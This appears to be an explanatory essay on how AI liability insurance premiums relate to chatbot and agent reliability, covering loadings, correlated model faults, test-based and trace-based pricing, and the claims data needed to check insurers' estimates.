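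Outsiders rarely know the loading either. If the loading could be anywhere from 20% to 200% and the claim rate anywhere from 1% to 10%, the same £60,000 premium is consistent with error rates from 0.2% to 5%.

Many real premiums reveal little about how reliable an AI system is. Joerg Proeve, an insurance consultant, explains in *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that technology companies can buy a standard policy with AI cover added. The insurer sets the price from revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, without assessing the AI system. Two firms that match on these measures would pay the same premium even if one firm's chatbot made errors ten times as often, at least until the claims arrived.

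### What else moves the price

Policy terms can hide large differences in reliability. If the insurer capped payouts at £30,000 a year, the premium would fall from £60,000 to £45,000. At a 4% claim rate, claims reach that cap at an error rate of 0.75%, so the insurer would charge about £45,000 whether the chatbot was wrong 1% or 10% of the time. With an excess of £100 on each claim, the insurer would pay out nothing, and the premium would reflect only the insurer's own costs.

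The price of insuring an AI system can also change with conditions in the insurance market, even if the system stays the same. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates how firms adopt AI. In its pricing formula, a rise of 0.2 in an index of market panic raises premiums by 7% if there have been no recent claims. An insurer whose capital has fallen 20 percentage points below a set threshold charges 20% more. The researchers chose these numbers for the simulation rather than estimating them from real premiums. Competition can also lower prices, as it did when cyber insurers undercharged before the ransomware attacks of 2020.

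Changes in the law affect how many errors lead to payments. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that American consumers filed about 800 lawsuits over AI in 2025, up 140% in a year. If an appeal court ruled that customers no longer had to prove negligence, and twice as many claims succeeded, the premium for insuring a chatbot could double without any change in the chatbot itself. Insurers find such rulings hard to predict. In the 1980s American liability insurance came close to collapse, partly because the law had changed in ways insurers had not foreseen.

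The average price also depends on which firms buy insurance. Suppose an insurer charges 1.5 times expected claims. Half of its clients are careful, with expected claims of £20,000 each, and half are careless, with expected claims of £60,000 each. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it charges everyone £60,000. Careful firms may decide that this is too much and leave. If they all do, the insurer has to charge the remaining firms £90,000. The average price rises by half even though no chatbot has become less accurate.

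*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a simulation of insurance for AI agents. When every user of the same product paid the same price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000. The low-risk customers left and the price rose towards the cost of insuring the financial firms.

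### Faults in a shared model

An insurer with many clients can normally predict its total claims quite well, because one client's bad year offsets another's good one. This does not work if the clients' chatbots all use the same underlying model and a faulty update affects them together.

Let *s* be the chance of such a fault in a given year, *A* the average claims per client in an ordinary year and *B* the average in a year with the fault. Xu and colleagues show that as the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claims per client approaches

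*s*(1 − *s*)(*B* − *A*)²

If clients' losses were independent, the variance would approach zero. The table uses an example in which *s* is 1%, *A* is £40,000, *B* is £1,040,000 and each client's ordinary claims have a standard deviation of £20,000. It shows standard deviations, which measure how much the average typically differs from its expected value.

| Number of policies | Variation from separate errors | Variation from the shared fault |
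|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20,000 | £99,500 |
| 100 | £2,000 | £99,500 |
| 10,000 | £200 | £99,500 |

Selling more policies almost eliminates the first kind of variation but does not reduce the second. The insurer has to keep enough capital for a bad year, and its clients have to pay for that.

In this example, the possible fault raises expected claims from £40,000 to £50,000, which takes the premium to £75,000 with the usual loading. To pay every claim in a bad year, the insurer needs another £965,000 per client. If investors want an extra 5% a year for risking that money, the premium rises by about another £48,000, to roughly £123,000, which is about twice the original price. The simple formula would then give an ordinary error rate of 2% for the chatbot, although the actual rate is still 1%.

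Insurers can avoid some of this cost by setting low limits and excluding faults in the underlying model. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes accumulation risk from AI as currently low or manageable in this way, but predicts that it will grow quickly. The Insurance Business article *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that some people in the industry think such warnings are overstated. The exclusions also make prices harder to interpret, because a cheap policy may not cover the fault that would affect the most customers.

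The chance of a shared fault is hard to estimate. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) points out that a hurricane starts outside the insured businesses and does more damage the stronger it is, and that insurers can measure its strength. They have no comparable measure for a bad model update. Past technology failures give some idea of the possible losses. An outage at a major provider in November 2025 cost an estimated $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Businesses notice an outage immediately, but a model could give plausible wrong answers for weeks before anyone noticed.

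Using models from several suppliers may help less than it seems. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) tested AI agents in simulated financial markets and found that the failures of two highly capable models from different companies were more closely correlated than those of two weaker models from the same company. A backup model from another supplier would keep a chatbot running during an outage but might repeat the first model's mistake. The size of the effect may differ for a chatbot that answers questions about refunds, because that task is very different from trading.

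Insurers can also make the same mistakes as one another. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that if several insurers use the same language model to process claims, the model could mistake threatened lawsuits for filed ones and distort all their calculations at once. Similar quotes from five insurers would then be little better evidence of an AI system's reliability than a quote from one.

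### What a refusal to insure can mean

An AI exclusion in an insurance policy often shows only that the insurer does not know how reliable AI systems are, not that it thinks they are unreliable.

An insurer might consider covering two chatbots that each give a million answers a year, where 4% of wrong answers lead to a £100 claim. The first has a long record of being wrong 3% of the time. Its expected claims are £120,000, so the insurer can charge £180,000 and make a profit. The second is new. The insurer thinks its error rate is probably 0.5%, but sees a one-in-ten chance that it is 10%. The average is 1.45%, which gives expected claims of £58,000, less than half the first chatbot's. The insurer may still refuse to cover it, because a 10% error rate would cost £400,000 and the insurer has little confidence in its one-in-ten estimate.

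Anthropic released its Mythos model only to selected partners. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model, but most insurers could not. In June 2026, Ed Pocock of Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, said that insurers "could end up loading for uncertainty rather than reflecting actual risk" (Mixides, 2026, *Gallagher Re calls for improved AI model assessment methods*).

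Sometimes an insurer could find out more about an AI system's reliability but would lose money by doing so. Running Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a set of tests, on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). An insurer cannot spend that much on a shop that pays a $1,000 premium, so it may add a standard exclusion however good the shop's chatbot is.

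### Prices based on tests

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers test each AI system and use the results to set the price. Its outline formula is

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation loading) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The first three terms give the expected loss. *Severity* is the cost of a failure, which insurers can estimate from past incidents and similar human mistakes. Red teaming helps them estimate the worst cases. *Probability* comes from the failure rate in performance evaluations.

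*Exposure* is how much the client uses the system. Insurers usually estimate this from revenue or size, but the report suggests counting the requests a client sends to its AI model, as some car insurers track driving. A firm whose chatbot answers ten questions a day would then no longer subsidise one whose chatbot answers ten thousand.

The remaining terms adjust the price for the system's design, the client's industry and the risk of shared faults. A client with stronger safeguards would pay less. Nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for good security.

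The main argument for using tests is that claims data goes out of date too quickly. The report estimates that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. Industry averages also hide differences between clients, because one company can build a good chatbot and another a bad one on the same model.

To price cover for the chatbot in the earlier example, an insurer might ask the chatbot 2,000 realistic questions. If the chatbot answers 20 of them wrongly in ways that would harm a customer, the estimated error rate is 1%, and the premium at a 4% claim rate is £60,000. With a sample this size, the true error rate could easily be from about 0.6% to 1.5%, which would mean premiums of £36,000 to £90,000. The insurer also has to guess the claim rate, because the test cannot measure how many customers would complain.

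If the insurer published its loading and the test result along with the premium, others could work out the claim rate it had assumed. That would be useful because companies rarely publish their claim rates.

### Objections to test-based prices

Nobody has shown publicly that test scores predict insurance claims. Proeve argues that an insurer needs a test result that correlates with the frequency of losses, a way to turn that result into an expected cost, and a model of how losses combine across many clients. He has not seen a public demonstration of all three together. The measured rate of false answers also changes with the questions, the tester, the version of the model and how the business uses the model.

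Two chatbots with the same test score could lead to very different compensation claims. Both might fail 1% of a general test, one on questions about opening hours and the other on questions about refunds, but few people will claim compensation for a wasted trip to a closed shop. A test predicts claims only if it includes the questions where a wrong answer costs customers money, in roughly the proportions that customers ask them.

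Gallagher Re made a related criticism of *benchmarks*, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. By June 2026, leading models scored so highly on some benchmarks that the results barely distinguished them. Developers also train models on material from the tests, which raises scores without making the models more reliable in use. Because benchmarks assess one model at a time, they do not show whether many clients' systems would fail together.

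This argument is weaker against testing a client's own chatbot with realistic questions, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that benchmarks are less useful for pricing a particular deployment. But a client that knows the insurer's questions could correct the chatbot's answers to them and ignore the rest. Insurers would have to keep changing the questions, which would make scores harder to compare over time.

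Another difficulty is independence, because Armilla and AIUC sell insurance for the AI systems they assess. Proeve contrasts this with policies that pay out according to measurements from a public weather station. A company that both tests and insures AI systems can lose sales if its test is too strict. It can also lose money if the test is too lenient, but only if it bears the losses. Beazley provides the insurance that AIUC sells, so AIUC may bear only part of the cost of a fault its test misses.

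Proeve proposes that an independent body do the measuring, much as credit rating agencies assess borrowers for lenders. Those agencies are an awkward model because the borrowers they rate usually pay them, and they badly misjudged mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. An independent tester would be more convincing if insurers jointly paid for it and published how well its past scores had predicted claims.

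If an insurer sets a premium by multiplying a test's error rate, say 1%, by fixed numbers, the premium adds no information about the AI system's reliability beyond the test result. This is true even if the test is excellent, and an outsider would learn more by reading the test report.

The price is informative when it differs from what the test score alone would imply. Suppose the client makes twice as many claims as the 1% score predicted, and the insurer raises the premium to £120,000 although the chatbot scores 1% again. The insurer has learned something that the test missed and that it could not have learned without claims, perhaps that real customers ask harder questions or are more willing to claim.

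### A study that prices each task

Xu and colleagues, who are computer scientists in Hong Kong and Hangzhou, worked out in detail how an insurer might price the use of AI agents. Their method uses the agent's *trace*, a log of every action it took during a task. Fixed rules score each action, mainly by whether anyone could undo it. Reading a file scores 0 for irreversibility and permanently deleting one scores 1. The method combines the scores with the value of what the customer has at stake to estimate the insured loss, *L*. The premium is then

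*P* = (1 + *θ*) × E[*L*] + *λ* × CVaR₉₅(*L*)

E[*L*] is the expected loss and *θ* is the ordinary loading. CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and *λ* determines how much the customer pays for that risk.

In the paper's worked example, an agent repairs a company's software for reading dates and then updates its live database. The first eight steps, such as reading files and running tests, carry little risk. The database update raises the estimated chance of failure from about 6% to 23%, and the estimate falls to 22% after a final check. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about $18,327. With *θ* at 5%, *λ* at 0.3 and a fixed charge of $50, the premium is $12,324. Almost half of the premium covers the worst cases, so someone who calculated the expected loss from the premium by assuming a 50% loading would overestimate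 it by about 27%.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated portfolio of 25,000 tasks, in five batches of 5,000. A single price for all users of the same AI product differed from the true expected loss by $17,700 on average, while the trace-based price differed from it by $569.

This is a much easier test than a real insurer would face. The simulation gave each task a true probability of failure and generated the trace from it with some random noise, so the traces were bound to be informative. The single price was also a weak comparison, because it applied to customers ranging from firms that only looked up documents, with an average of $2,000 at stake, to financial firms with $250,000. An insurer could remove much of the single price's error by asking what the client does.

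On 5,000 real runs of AI coding agents, the traces were far less informative. The trace score ranked a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also used 1,000 real coding runs to test whether traces could help prevent losses. The agents' actions were real, but the researchers used rules to assign the customers and dollar amounts. Stopping the agent for review whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of runs by 72%. This required reviewing only 18.8% of runs. A simpler rule, which intervened whenever the agent used a dangerous type of tool, affected 25.7% of runs and left larger losses. More accurate pricing alone did not reduce these losses, because it changed only who paid for them.

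An expert then checked the suggested labels for 300 of the runs and left 295 unchanged. The expert saw each suggestion before deciding, which makes agreement more likely. The explanation of the loss was judged fully convincing in only 53.7% of runs and partly convincing in the rest. The audit suggests that the rules are sensible but provides little evidence on whether the dollar amounts are right, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge.

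They used 31 public cases to set the scale of losses and had no insurance claims to check the amounts against. They present their results as a comparison of pricing methods, not as rates an insurer could charge. The $569 figure is the distance from a simulated true value, so it does not show that insurers can price real AI agents to within a few hundred dollars.

The simulation shows that insurers with better measurements would still need a loading, an extra charge for the worst cases. Without it, premiums rarely covered a year's claims and costs, even when they were based on traces. With *λ* set at 1, premiums were sufficient 79.8% of the time, but only 51.5% of tasks were then worth insuring without human review or other controls. A high premium for a reliable agent could therefore be reasonable.

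### Comparisons that would reveal more

It is hard to judge reliability from a single premium, but comparing two can help if most of the other influences on them are the same. Suppose one insurer covers the refund chatbots of two similar online shops on identical terms. Each chatbot gives a million answers a year, and the premiums are £60,000 and £30,000. The loading, the state of the market and the law should affect both premiums about equally. If the shops' customers are also equally likely to claim, the insurer apparently expects the second chatbot to make half as many harmful errors. The comparison does not show the actual error rates, which could be 1% and 0.5% or 4% and 2%.

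Comparing one deployer's premium before and after it changes its model would also be useful. If the premium falls from £60,000 to £45,000, part of the drop may reflect lower prices across the market. Suppose the same insurer cut prices by 10% for similar clients that kept their old models. With its old model, this client would have paid about £54,000, so the new model seems to account for the remaining drop of about 17%, from £54,000 to £45,000. Asking the insurer to quote for both models on the same day would be a cleaner method.

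Quotes for different limits can reveal how likely an insurer thinks a very large loss is. If cover up to £1 million costs £60,000 and cover up to £5 million costs £66,000, the extra £4 million of cover costs £6,000. If that price includes a 50% loading on top of expected claims, the insurer expects to pay an average of £4,000 in claims on the extra cover. If any loss above £1 million would use up the whole £4 million, the insurer puts the chance of such a loss at about one in 1,000. Insurers usually charge a higher loading for rare, large losses, so the insurer's real estimate may be lower.

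Policies that pay according to measured performance, like Munich Re's, avoid the problem of the claim rate. If a policy pays £500,000 when the error rate exceeds 1%, and its £30,000 premium includes a 50% loading on the expected payout, the insurer expects to pay £20,000 on average. It therefore puts the chance that the error rate will exceed 1% at 4%.

A supplier's own guarantee could be even more informative, because the supplier may have logs that no insurer can see. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that the value of AI companies will depend increasingly on their ability to price, insure and guarantee the results of their systems. A supplier that charges little for a guarantee to refund every harmful error either expects few errors or is willing to lose money to win customers. Comparing the guarantee's price with the refunds the supplier later pays would help to show which.

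### The claims data insurers would need to publish

All these comparisons show what insurers believe. Researchers would need to compare prices with later losses to find out whether the insurers are right, and very little of that information is public.

Insurers may not recognise all their AI claims. Rosanes (2026), in *AI losses are hiding inside existing policies, Allianz Commercial warns*, reports that confirmed AI claims understate insurers' exposure because some losses fall under cyber, directors' and liability policies. Allianz's *AI Risk* describes losses as lagging behind the use of AI. A low number of AI claims in 2026 could therefore mean that AI systems are reliable, that insurers have recorded the losses under other types of policy, or that the losses have not yet appeared.

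Public databases of AI incidents rarely include exact costs, and they depend on someone noticing and reporting a failure. AIUC combined several public sources and found that reported incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use of advanced AI grew by about 350% a year. Reported incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80% over the two years. The systems may have improved, or people may have reported a smaller share of failures as AI became ordinary. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which published the figures, warns that the data is too noisy for strong conclusions.

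The report recommends that insurers build a shared incident database that records the type of system, model, harm, estimated loss and cause. It also recommends that regulators collect data on the number of AI policies, premiums and loss ratios, as American regulators already do for cyber insurance. Loss ratios would help outsiders estimate the loading. A 50% loading corresponds to an expected loss ratio of 67%, so an actual ratio of 30% over several years would suggest that insurers were charging far more than the risk required.

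Connecting insurance prices with AI reliability would require more detailed data, which insurers could publish for groups of similar clients without naming the clients.

| Data for each group of clients | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Number of answers or tasks | How many claims arise per million uses |
| Test scores when the insurer set the price | Whether the tests predict claims |
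| Underlying model and version | Whether losses have a shared cause |
| Premiums, limits, excesses and exclusions | Whether a low price reflects fewer errors or less cover |
| Claims made, rejected and paid | Whether the insurer's estimates were right |
| Errors found in a random sample of logs | What share of errors lead to claims |

The last row matters most because even perfect claims data would leave the £60,000 premium ambiguous without it. 400 actual claims could come from 10,000 errors or from 40,000. A reviewer who found 100 harmful errors in a random sample of 10,000 answers would largely settle the question.

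Governments could also make companies more willing to share information. In November 2026 a White House task force recommended that federal agencies limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). The proposal concerned cyber incidents, so it would reveal little about chatbots that give customers wrong answers. It would also reduce the pressure that liability puts on companies, in exchange for better information.

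No single insurer is likely to have enough large claims to check whether its tests predict them. Suppose clients with good test scores have one large claim a year for every 200 policies, and clients with poor scores have one for every 100. An insurer with 1,000 clients in each group would expect five large claims a year from the first group and ten from the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 clients in each group, it would expect 50 and 100, and a difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Few insurers will sell that many AI policies soon, so they would have to pool their claims data, as anaesthetists' insurers did.
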